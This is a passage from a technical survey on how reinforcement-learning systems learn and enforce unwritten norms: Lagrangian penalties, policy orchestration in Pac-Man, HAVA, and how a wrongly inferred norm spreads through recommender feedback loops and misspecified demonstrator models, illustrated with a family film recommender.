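ACOL needed so many answers in the driving simulation partly because it fixes each round's questions in advance and discards the answers from earlier rounds. Otherwise, the error margins it uses to guarantee a correct result would not be valid. The much faster version keeps every answer and chooses one question at a time. In theory this requires wider margins, but Lindner and colleagues set narrower ones by trial and error and so gave up the guarantee.

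A teacher can also answer with a new demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robotics method that chooses the start and goal points for that demonstration. The points must be safe with a required probability, but close enough to the suspected forbidden region that the demonstrator has to pass along its edge. Such a demonstration shows more about the boundary than one that stays far from it.

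Spoken objections can be more informative than yes-or-no answers. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, October 2026) presents TRACE, a program that learns from remarks such as "I wanted something from the 90s". TRACE extracts a constraint from a remark and treats it as a guess. It then recommends several films that satisfy the constraint, abandons it if a reply contradicts it, and adopts it if none does.

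Remarks that name the problem can greatly reduce the number of guesses TRACE has to test, which otherwise grows with the number of candidate constraints. With such remarks, it grows with the number of true constraints divided by the probability that a useful remark identifies a missing one. For 1,000 candidates, three true constraints and a probability of one half, these quantities are 1,000 and 6. In a film-recommendation task, TRACE's final recommendation was correct 73% of the time after at most 20 trial recommendations, and 86% after at most 60. Methods that prompted a language model with the same feedback reached at most 42% and 48%, respectively.

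Li and colleagues designed TRACE to find one good film, and their test is weaker for a recommender that has to choose every evening. Suppose the program guesses that only animated films are acceptable. If one of the best available films is animated, the guess counts as harmless under the theory, and the test is not meant to reject it. The parents might approve every animated film TRACE proposes and never mention that other films would also have been fine.

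## Enforcing a norm across sequences of actions

When choices have later consequences, as in a Markov decision process (MDP), a system can enforce a learned norm by blocking forbidden actions. It can also penalize violations and raise the penalty until they fall within the allowed limit, or switch to another policy whenever the norm applies.

### Blocking actions and pricing them

An action mask removes the forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses, so no reward can outweigh the norm. But the mask also has to block actions that lead to a violation later, such as driving the car with bad brakes at full speed too close to the wall. A simple mask also can't express a limit on an average, such as showing a frightening film on at most one evening in five, because no single film breaks the limit.

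The Lagrangian method can handle such averages. It trains the policy $\pi$ on the reward minus a price $p$ for each unit of cost. It then compares the policy's expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ with the cap $\epsilon$ and adjusts the price:

$$p \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; p + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the penalty weight reacts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weight rises while the cost is above the cap and can fall once the policy's cost is safely below it.

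Suppose again that a penalty of 2.39 stars limits frightening films to 20% of evenings, and that the share rises to 40% when the best comedies leave the catalogue. If the program adjusts the penalty once a month with a step size of 1, the penalty rises by only 0.2 stars, and the share is still 36% the next month. With a step size of 10, the penalty rises by 2 stars and the share drops to 8%, then returns to 22% a month later.

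If the penalty weight adjusts too slowly, violations last longer, and if it adjusts too quickly, it overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the resulting swings lead to violations during training. The usual update only adds up past excesses over the limit. They made the weight also respond to the current excess and to how fast the constrained quantity is changing, which dampens the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that also corrects for disturbances. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate weight for each state. Such a network can penalize safe states near dangerous ones too heavily, or lose a justified penalty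 as the policy changes and visits other states.

For some limits, no fixed weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Its method gives the policy the current weights as input and keeps adjusting them while the policy is in use.

With an unwritten norm, the cost has to come from an inferred constraint, so the Lagrangian method enforces only that constraint.

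### Switching between policies

Policy orchestration, which Noothigattu and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns separate policies for the reward and the norm. The system learns a reward-seeking policy $\pi_R$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because it has only demonstrations of the norm, it uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function $\hat R_C$ from them, then learns a norm-following policy $\pi_C$ by reinforcement learning on $\hat R_C$. At every step, an orchestrator chooses which policy acts, using a contextual bandit whose two arms are the policies.

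The orchestrator chooses by Thompson sampling, with a few features of the current state as its context. The chosen policy's action leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and earns a reward $r^R(t)$ from the environment and a reward $r^C(t)$ from the learned function. The orchestrator then updates its estimate for the policy $k$ that acted, using the payoff

$$r_k(t) = \lambda\left(r^C(t) + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R(t) + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\right)$$

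The user sets the weight $\lambda$. At 0 the reward-seeking policy should always act, and at 1 the norm-following policy should.

$V^R(s_{t+1})$ is the total reward that $\pi_R$ would earn from the new state onward, and $V^C(s_{t+1})$ is the total learned reward that $\pi_C$ would earn from the same point. A step can break no norm and still lead to a state from which even $\pi_C$ could not avoid a violation. $V^C$ is low in such a state, which lowers the payoff of the policy that led there. Both terms are approximations, because each assumes that a single policy will act from then on, while the orchestrator may keep switching.

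*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons not to let the norm-following policy act all the time. People who demonstrate a norm well may be poor at earning reward, and the orchestrator may find a combination of policies that respects the norm and earns more than any of them did. Demonstrations may also be missing for parts of the task where collecting them would be dangerous or expensive.

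The researchers also considered combining the two objectives earlier in the process. They could have added the learned reward to the environment's reward and trained one policy on the sum. Or they could have used $\pi_R$ to generate demonstrations, mixed these with the original ones, and run IRL on the whole collection. They chose to combine policies because the result is easier to interpret. An observer can see which policy acted at each step, and auditors have a record to examine. If the orchestrator is simple enough, the observer can also see why it chose that policy.

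However, the orchestrator can take only actions that one of its policies proposes. Suppose $\pi_R$ would show a horror film and $\pi_C$ a nature documentary. The daughter might enjoy a comedy almost as much as the horror film, and her parents might accept it almost as readily as the documentary. The orchestrator would never show the comedy, because it is neither policy's first choice. A single policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards could choose it.

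### The Pac-Man test

Noothigattu and colleagues tested orchestration on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase Pac-Man. For 40 frames after eating one of two capsules, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The norm was not to eat ghosts, and the system had to learn it from examples.

The system learned from 100 demonstrations by a program. The researchers trained this program with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost and made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error.

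Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy alone averaged 1,675.86 points out of a possible 2,170 or so. The norm-following policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most about 1,370, so this policy also played well.

The researchers then trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of $\lambda$ and tested it on another 100. With $\lambda$ at 0.215 or below it ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. On the learned scale, which the researchers had adjusted to match the game's, eating a ghost costs about 930 points. Counting only immediate rewards, it pays to eat a ghost as long as

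$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 200 \;>\; \lambda \cdot 930$$

which is true for $\lambda$ below about 0.18. The value terms and the simplicity of the bandit may explain the remaining difference. Every ghost has the same price, so if one is worth eating, the others usually are too. It would therefore be hard to find a $\lambda$ that enforced a norm such as "at most one ghost per game", and a designer who set the weight slightly too low would get a program that ignored the norm.

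At moderate values above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy while the ghosts are dangerous, since Pac-Man cannot eat them then. When Pac-Man eats a capsule, the orchestrator switches to the norm-following policy until the ghosts recover.

Nobody programmed this pattern, but the researchers made it easy to find by limiting the orchestrator's information about the game. Apart from a constant, its only input was the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat, the feature that matters most for the norm. They chose this input to bring out the switching, so the test does not show that an orchestrator could find the relevant feature among many, or work without it.

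### A learned reward that mixes norm and score

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to how this system represents its norm. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality, self-interest and other standards of conduct have in common. An action can be right by one standard and wrong by another, so anyone who calls a program's behavior moral has to say which standard they mean. In reinforcement learning, a reward function can serve as the standard, but the ordinary reward defines what is good for the program, so a separate function has to define what is morally good.

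According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the norm-following policy is not based on a separate moral function. The demonstrator avoided ghosts but also played for points, so IRL returned a reward that combines the two. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore mixes playing well with behaving well. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling anything this system does moral. They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never call $\pi_C$ the "ethical policy", but think the work implies that it is one.

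The table confirms that the reward is mixed. It lists the game's own rewards, the rewards used to train the demonstrator, and the rewards that IRL inferred from the demonstrations, adjusted to the game's scale.

| Event | Game | Demonstrator | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −800 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −225 |

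A function that described only the norm would assign zero to everything except eating ghosts. The inferred function gives a penalty of 225 to a player who loses without eating a ghost, about a quarter of the penalty for eating one. A designer who used it to measure violations would therefore count poor play as a violation. The extra terms also make $\lambda$ harder to interpret, because points for dots and for winning enter both halves of the orchestrator's payoff.

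But the mixture does little harm to the norm-following policy itself. Eating all 97 dots and winning is worth about 317 on the inferred scale, so a win with one ghost eaten comes to about −613. Losing at once without eating a ghost comes to −225. If future rewards are not discounted, the inferred reward ranks every game in which Pac-Man eats no ghosts above every game in which it eats one. The points only decide among games that respect the norm. (Knoks and Slavkovik print the original weight for winning as 0.5507, when it is 0.05507. With their figure, winning with one ghost eaten would be better than losing at once, and the mixture would be a more serious problem.)

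The best reply to the objection is that designers can separate the norm from the score. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) do this by subtracting the learned penalties from their work on soft constraints from the known task reward. For the true Pac-Man rewards, the penalty would be 1,000 for eating a ghost and zero for everything else. Noothigattu and colleagues knew the game's reward, so they could have tried to learn this penalty as a separate function.

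They could not have just subtracted the game's reward from the inferred one, however, because IRL only loosely determines the sizes of rewards. If the inferred weights are scaled so that a dot is worth 10 points, the subtraction gives penalties of about 3,600 for eating a ghost, 325 for losing and 306 for winning, which would wrongly imply that the norm also forbids winning. Glazier and colleagues avoid this by holding the task reward fixed during inference and learning only the penalty.

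Designers can also learn the norm from people who are not doing the learner's task. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever their goals. Their program penalizes the learner for being too inclined toward actions that people hardly ever take, and rewards it for moving toward actions that people nearly always take. In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from the far side of a room with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The human data came from simulated people who were not fetching milk but wandering at random, usually avoiding the quiet babies and comforting the crying ones. The robot learned to do the same and comforted more babies than the simulated people did. But the method would also penalize harmless actions that are rare, and because it trains a single policy,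 it does not record when the norm affected a choice.

Separating the norm from the score only partly answers the objection, because the learned penalty may reflect habits that have nothing to do with ethics. This matters if designers claim to have taught a program ethical values, but much less if they claim only that it avoids what the demonstrators avoided.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want a system to represent several moral considerations, which a single penalty does not do. They see more promise in work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward function and maximize them in order of importance. Their main reservation is that this order is fixed. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than another person's welfare.

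### Later ways of combining norm and reward

Glazier and colleagues also built an orchestrator based on multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose among several options. In this model, a person attends to one consideration at a time. At each step, the orchestrator runs many short rounds. In each round, it picks either the task or the norm at random, according to set weights. For each action, it takes how strongly the corresponding policy favors that action, subtracts the average for the other actions, and adds the result to the action's running total. Similar actions reduce each other's totals. After the last round, the orchestrator takes the action with the highest total.

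This orchestrator can choose a compromise that neither policy ranks first. Suppose the reward-seeking policy would pick a horror film, a comedy or a documentary with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the norm-following policy would pick them with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the comedy a probability of 1/3, and at least one of the other films is always at least as likely. People tend to choose the compromise most often in such cases, and the psychological model can reproduce this.

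Glazier and colleagues compared their orchestrator with weighted averaging on 100 random grids, using penalties inferred from demonstrations. The orchestrator found shorter paths and broke fewer constraints at every balance between task and norm. They did not include the bandit from the Pac-Man test. The demonstrations came from a program that planned optimally, so the experiment does not show that the orchestrator's choices resemble those of real people.

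In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), members of the same group later used this model as the slower of two ways to choose a move. The faster way relies on past experience. A controller uses the slower one when experience is scarce, confidence is low or results are worse than usual, provided the expected gain justifies the time. The combined system earned more reward and took less time overall. But the researchers measured how human-like its behavior was by comparing it with the same psychological model, so this work does not provide the missing human evidence either.

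In all these orchestrators, somebody still has to set the balance between task and norm. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, instead infer it from a person's answers. Their program learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, combines these with the task reward in a weighted sum, and trains one policy on the result. From time to time it shows a person two recent trajectories, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, and asks which is better. It assumes that the person prefers $\tau_i$ with probability

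$$\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(\tau_i)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(\tau_i)} + e^{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(\tau_j)}}$$

where $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ lists the total of each reward and $\mathbf{w}$ the unknown weights. The program updates its estimate of the weights after each answer and looks for pairs whose comparison would narrow them down most. With such a program, the parents could compare two sample months of films instead of adjusting a slider.

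In one test, a simulated agent could spend its 75 steps fighting a fire or helping six lost people. The comparisons favored saving more people, then spending more time on the fire. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and fought the fire for 40.08 steps. A method that learned its reward entirely from comparisons saved 5.62 people and fought the fire for only 12.32 steps, even after 1,000 comparisons. Part of MORAL's advantage comes from demonstrations and the task reward, which the other method did not use. The comparisons also came from a program that was always consistent, and in another test the results became much worse when a tenth of the answers were random.

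The demonstrations in the fire test came from a program trained only to save people, so the learned reward did not also reflect the goal of fighting fires. Human demonstrations will rarely show a norm in isolation, because people usually follow norms while doing something else.

MORAL also resisted harmful instructions when the experts agreed on a norm. Two simulated experts had different goals, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues combined only the rewards learned from these experts and gave answers that favored breaking more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because no weighting of the two rewards could favor breakage. This protection disappears if one of the combined rewards doesn't reflect the norm. When the researchers included a reward for delivering packages that didn't account for vases, giving it more weight led to more broken vases. Peschl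 and colleagues say that combining rewards lets MORAL find the best compromises, but makes it harder to interpret than policy orchestration.

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine a mask with a price that depends on past behavior. Written safety and legal rules form the mask: if the system chooses a forbidden action, the closest permitted action replaces it. Norms learned from data affect the reward through the system's "reputation" $w$, a number from 0 to 1. A positive reward is multiplied by $w$ and a negative one by $2-w$, so a system with a poor reputation gains less from success and loses more from failure. After each action, the reputation becomes

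$$w_{t+1} = \min\left\{\, w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\;\; \delta_t \,\right\}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the action complied with the norms and lower if it did not, so a violation reduces the reputation at once. The designer sets how fast the reputation recovers by choosing $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the reputation takes four compliant actions to rise from 0 to 1, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes 45.

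In a small grid with a norm against crossing a lawn, the shortest route across the lawn had a value of 86 and the route around it had a value of 67 when the system's reputation took four steps to recover from a violation. The violation lowered the value little because the reputation had recovered before the system reached the goal and collected its large reward. When recovery took nine steps, the best route across the lawn had a value of 27, and the route around it still had a value of 67.

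Varys and colleagues also tested HAVA in a traffic simulator, where a car had to cross a junction. The written rules covered the speed limit, right of way and collisions, and the learned norm described how quickly drivers normally speed up and slow down.

| Norms used | Steps to cross | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Written and learned | 225 | Stopped to give way, accelerated normally |
| Written only | 150 | Accelerated abruptly |
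| Learned only | 160 | Accelerated normally, did not stop to give way |
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Stopped to give way |

HAVA's driving did not differ significantly from that of the simulated humans ($p = 0.42$), but this does not prove that the two are the same. The "human" drivers followed a standard traffic model with varied speeds and accelerations. Varys and colleagues also chose the slow recovery of 45 steps after cars crossed too quickly, in about 200 steps, under two faster settings.

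*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes putting a similar filter for non-negotiable rules in front of an orchestrator that switches between policies, but reports no experiments.

When a written rule and a learned norm conflict, HAVA always breaks the learned norm. This makes sense at a junction, where the written rules cover the most dangerous mistakes. But the parents' most important norm is unwritten. Under HAVA, showing their daughter a film likely to give her nightmares would damage the recommender's reputation, but the recommender could still do it.

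## How a wrongly inferred norm spreads

A learned norm that is wrong about one film in a thousand can affect every evening's recommendations, because a recommender does not pick films at random. How far the error spreads also depends on whether anyone sees its effects and what the designers do with the system's records.

### Reward-seeking finds the gaps

Suppose the catalogue contains 1,000 films, of which the parents would forbid 50, and the learned filter misses 2% of the forbidden ones. One forbidden film then passes, along with the 950 acceptable films. A recommender that picked among these 951 at random would show it about 0.1% of the time, or once in two and a half years of daily use. A recommender that always picks the film with the highest predicted reward will show it every time if it scores highest. (If the recommender never repeats a film, it will show this one on the first evening.)

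The miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm. If the daughter loves horror, perhaps 10 of the 50 forbidden films have higher predicted rewards than any acceptable film. If the filter misses each forbidden film independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one of these ten passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

In a catalogue ten times as large, with 100 such films, the chance is 87%. The filter is as accurate as before, but one gap near the top of the ranking is enough.

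These figures are only arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues planned maze routes with imperfect learned maps, but they did not compare them with random routes.

If the daughter gives the forbidden film five stars, the recommender raises its estimate of how likely she is to like such films and searches for others that the filter has missed.

### Blocked films produce no data

Suppose the filter is too strict and permits only animation. The daughter never sees a live-action film, so she never rates one, and the recommender's predictions for live-action films do not improve. The parents see only films they approve of and have no reason to complain. If the filter were too loose, they might notice the mistake by walking in during a horror film.

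Something similar can happen when no norm is involved. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it seldom shows them that subject and so collects little evidence of its mistake. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, call the feedback about such rarely shown content "self-censoring". Their evidence comes from a 2022 experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform.

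For about a week, the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, the opposite of its intended effect. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

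Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, and that these users' responses to the sleep videos led it to show them more of this and related content. The randomization supports the effect on usage, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers used changes in people's feeds to infer what the recommender had learned. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. New habits, such as watching later at night, may explain part of the change.

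In this case, the loop corrected an underestimate of what people enjoyed, but it also worked against the norm the campaign was meant to promote. A single extra video could start the correction because the platform had never banned such videos, whereas a hard filter would block even the first one. And even if the recommender showed the daughter a live-action film, it would learn how much she enjoyed it but not whether her parents approved. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the parents about a sample of the blocked films.

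### A rule that works until something changes

A norm tied to the wrong feature can look almost perfect. Suppose 48 of the 50 forbidden films are labeled as horror, the other two are harrowing dramas, and no acceptable film carries the horror label. A ban on horror matches the parents' judgment on 998 of the 1,000 films. If the service adds 200 war films, 60 of which would give the daughter nightmares, the ban fails to block 62 of the 110 forbidden films. It still matches the parents' judgment on about 95% of the catalogue, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy might not worry.

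A change in who is watching can have the same effect. Suppose an older cousin visits every Friday, and the parents allow horror then. If the system records the day but not who is in the room, it may learn that horror is acceptable on Fridays. The rule works until the cousin moves away, after which the recommender still offers horror on Fridays, when the daughter is watching alone.

Sometimes no amount of earlier data could have revealed the difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveler on a slippery grid. If the traveler chooses "right", they move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way.

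Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for any move that ends farther right and −1 for any move that ends farther left. A second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Neither rewards moves straight up or down. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 point under both functions, because $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$, and the averages for the other three choices also match. Once the floor is dry and travelers go where they intend, going right earns the most points under the first function, and going left earns the most under the second.

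### When filtered choices become demonstrations

The errors can grow if designers use the system's own choices as new examples of acceptable behavior. Suppose the film service retrains its filter every year on the films it has shown without complaint. The following three rounds use invented rates. Each new filter blocks a fifth of the acceptable films that the previous one permitted, because the recommender happened to show nothing like them. For every forbidden film that passed the previous filter, the new one admits one more of the same kind.

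| Round | Source of the examples | Acceptable films permitted, out of 950 | Forbidden films permitted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parents | 760 | 1 |
| 2 | Choices under the first filter | 608 | 2 |
| 3 | Choices under the second filter | 486 | 4 |

By the third round, the filter blocks almost half of the acceptable films and admits four times as many forbidden ones as it did at first. But the designers would find no errors if they tested each new filter on the latest records, because those records contain only films that the filter permits.

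With maximum likelihood inference, the loop can also make the system very confident about a mistaken ban. Suppose the first filter wrongly blocks a film that the family, if free to choose, would watch on one evening in ten. The new records never contain that film. If the algorithm assumes that the family was free to choose it, $N$ evenings without the film make a ban more likely by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.1)^N}$$

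which is about 24 after 30 evenings and 13,000 after 90. None of this is evidence about the parents, because the filter made the film unavailable. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling avoids this problem by never updating its acceptability estimates in use, so its errors stay but do not feed on themselves.

Recommenders commonly estimate taste by learning from their own output. *TGR* (2026) describes an industrial recommender whose engineers introduced a new way of finding candidate items, then gradually added the resulting recommendations and user responses to the training data. They did this to reduce bias, since the earlier data reflected what older components had shown. They also kept a group of users without the new component to keep measuring its effect.

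On some services, recommendations produce most of the available records of user behavior. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou et al., 2026) reports that Netflix's recommender drives about 80% of viewing, which totaled 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. A norm learned from these records would largely reflect what the recommender offered.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated how such loops develop over two years. The researchers started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and retrained eight kinds of recommender every month. Each simulated user followed the recommendations with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when people consume all items equally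 and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption.

In the Amazon simulation, recommendations generally concentrated purchases on popular items. For the recommender with the strongest effect, the final Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. The effect on Last.fm was much smaller. Individual users' choices also became more concentrated over time, even when nobody followed the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated users often returned to items they had chosen before, which can narrow their choices without any recommender.

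The Netflix experiment shows that recommenders do not have to concentrate viewing on the most popular titles. For 60 days in 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of the recommender with one that engineers kept improving, across more than 8.5 million subscribers. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the least popular. The researchers, all Netflix employees at the time, think that better algorithms need less data to predict who would like a less popular title. But the comparison covers many improvements at once, so it does not isolate the effect of training a recommender on its own output.

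All these studies concern what people like or consume. The loop in which a system learns a norm from its own filtered choices is still a theoretical argument. The loop's speed, and even its direction, would depend on how designers select the new examples.

### The wrong model of the demonstrator

A designer who retrains on filtered choices treats the recommender as if it were a parent, but smaller mistakes about the demonstrator can also distort the inferred norm. Suppose the parents choose a four-star comedy over the first film of a series, which their daughter would give five stars. They expect the series to lead to an argument the next evening, making that evening worth one star, but they expect another four-star evening after the comedy. If they weight tomorrow's stars at 90% of tonight's, the comedy is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 7.6$ and the series $5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5.9$. If an algorithm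 assumes they consider only tonight, they appear to give up a star for no reason, and the algorithm could infer that the first film is forbidden.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions reward inference can tolerate. If a learner assumes that the demonstrator always behaves optimally, any departure from this model can lead it to a reward function with different optimal policies. But a learner that assumes choices are noisy, with better actions more likely, still finds the right optimal policies when the demonstrator follows a different noisy rule, as long as the best actions remain the most likely. None of the standard models guarantees a correct result if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world.

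Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a similar ranking of policies, as they had previously presumed it would. The 2022 analysis only distinguished reward functions that were equivalent to the true one from those that were not. The 2024 work measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Two nearly unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If there is any error in the discount factor, the theory cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5.

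Suppose a traveler can go straight to a goal or pass through one state on the way. The reward function is then altered to add 90 points for entering that state and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two changes cancel, because $90 - 0.90 \times 100 = 0$. With a factor of 0.89, they add 1 point to the detour, so a detour that was half a point worse than the direct route becomes half a point better. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.90 cannot distinguish the original reward function from the altered one, even though the best route for a traveler whose factor is 0.89 depends on which one is used.

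This example depends on two enormous rewards that almost cancel, which seems unlikely in a real person's preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the possible reward functions could exclude such cases. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) restricts them to some extent, because if the reward is known and costs cannot be negative, the algorithm cannot make any step more attractive than the known reward makes it.

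However, knowing the reward makes ICRL more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how randomly people choose. In ordinary reward inference, such an error only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. In ICRL, the scale of the reward is already fixed, so the error distorts the inferred constraint instead, as with the false ban in the commuter example.

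Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about reward inference. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a very large error in the reward. But in their proof, the demonstrator's behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they prove that

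$$E\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\; E_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. $\pi^*$ is how the person actually behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts they would behave with the true reward. The constant $\kappa$ is larger when small changes in the reward make the behavior much less likely. Halving the model's average error also halves the bound on the squared reward error.

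Hong and colleagues found that, in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of human behavior did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They tested several simulated biases and one derived from real people's play. These results are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than a worst-case theorem, though they come from simple tasks.

Skalse and Abate have two main objections to the bound. First, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. (The parents' forty evenings of comedies fit three different bans equally well.) Second, the squared difference can be a misleading measure of error. If all rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of the policies.

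Designers can also allow for mistakes explicitly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method in which designers state how much reward each demonstrator might lose through imperfect choices. The method then keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's loss stays within that limit. If the parents might lose up to one star an evening through inattention, their choice of a four-star comedy over a five-star shark film is no longer evidence of a ban. This allowance also makes weak but real norms harder to detect.

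### One mistake used twice

In policy orchestration, Noothigattu and colleagues use the same inferred reward both to train the norm-following policy and to score the orchestrator's choices.

Suppose the inferred reward contains no penalty for harrowing dramas. The norm-following policy may then recommend one, and the orchestrator will score it well because it uses the same incomplete function. If the parents notice the problem and put all the weight on the norm, they increase the faulty function's influence. If a second, independent check also missed 2% of forbidden films, the expected share passing both would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500, but applying the same function twice would leave it at 1 in 50.

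An error in the inferred rewards can barely change the policy learned from them and still affect the orchestrator. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their inference method on 100 games played by the reward-seeking policy, for which they knew the true rewards. After scaling to match the game, the inferred rewards were about 2 for a dot, 122 for winning, 249 for eating a ghost and −837 for losing, compared with true values of 10, 500, 200 and −500. The researchers considered the two sets almost equivalent because they led to nearly the same optimal behavior. But the orchestrator adds the inferred reward to the game's own, so the sizes affect which policy it chooses. The researchers did not test a deliberately wrong norm, so its effect on both the learned policy and the orchestrator's choices follows from how the algorithm works and has not been measured.

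### Copies of a constraint

Designers have good reason to reuse a learned constraint, but doing so also copies its errors. Reuse spares the next family from having to provide demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues count the ability to generalize across environments among the main advantages of ICRL.

Suppose 10,000 families have the same norm and the same 50 forbidden films. If each family's recommender learned its own filter and missed 2% of these films at random, each forbidden film would pass in about 200 households. If all of them used copies of one filter that missed a single film, that film would pass in all 10,000 households and the other 49 in none. Both cases have 10,000 gaps in total. An engineer could find the gaps in separate filters by comparing them, because about 9,800 would block a film that 200 allowed. Comparing copies would not reveal the error, because they all have the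 same gap, but once somebody finds it, one correction can fix every copy.

Copies of a wrongly inferred norm may also be wrong in new ways when they are used under different conditions. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that if a learned reward function has the right optimal policies, it still has them when only the starting state changes. This is not guaranteed if actions have different effects or if the new system discounts future rewards differently. For constraints, the clearest case is the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system cannot avoid failure. A limit of this kind learned from a car with good brakes can be too loose for a car with bad ones.

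## Auditing an inferred norm

Only the parents can say whether the recommender has learned their norm correctly, and they will not review every film it might propose. An audit should therefore ask them about the cases most likely to expose a mistake. Part of the audit should happen before the daughter starts using the recommender, and the rest has to continue for as long as she uses it.

### Tests before use

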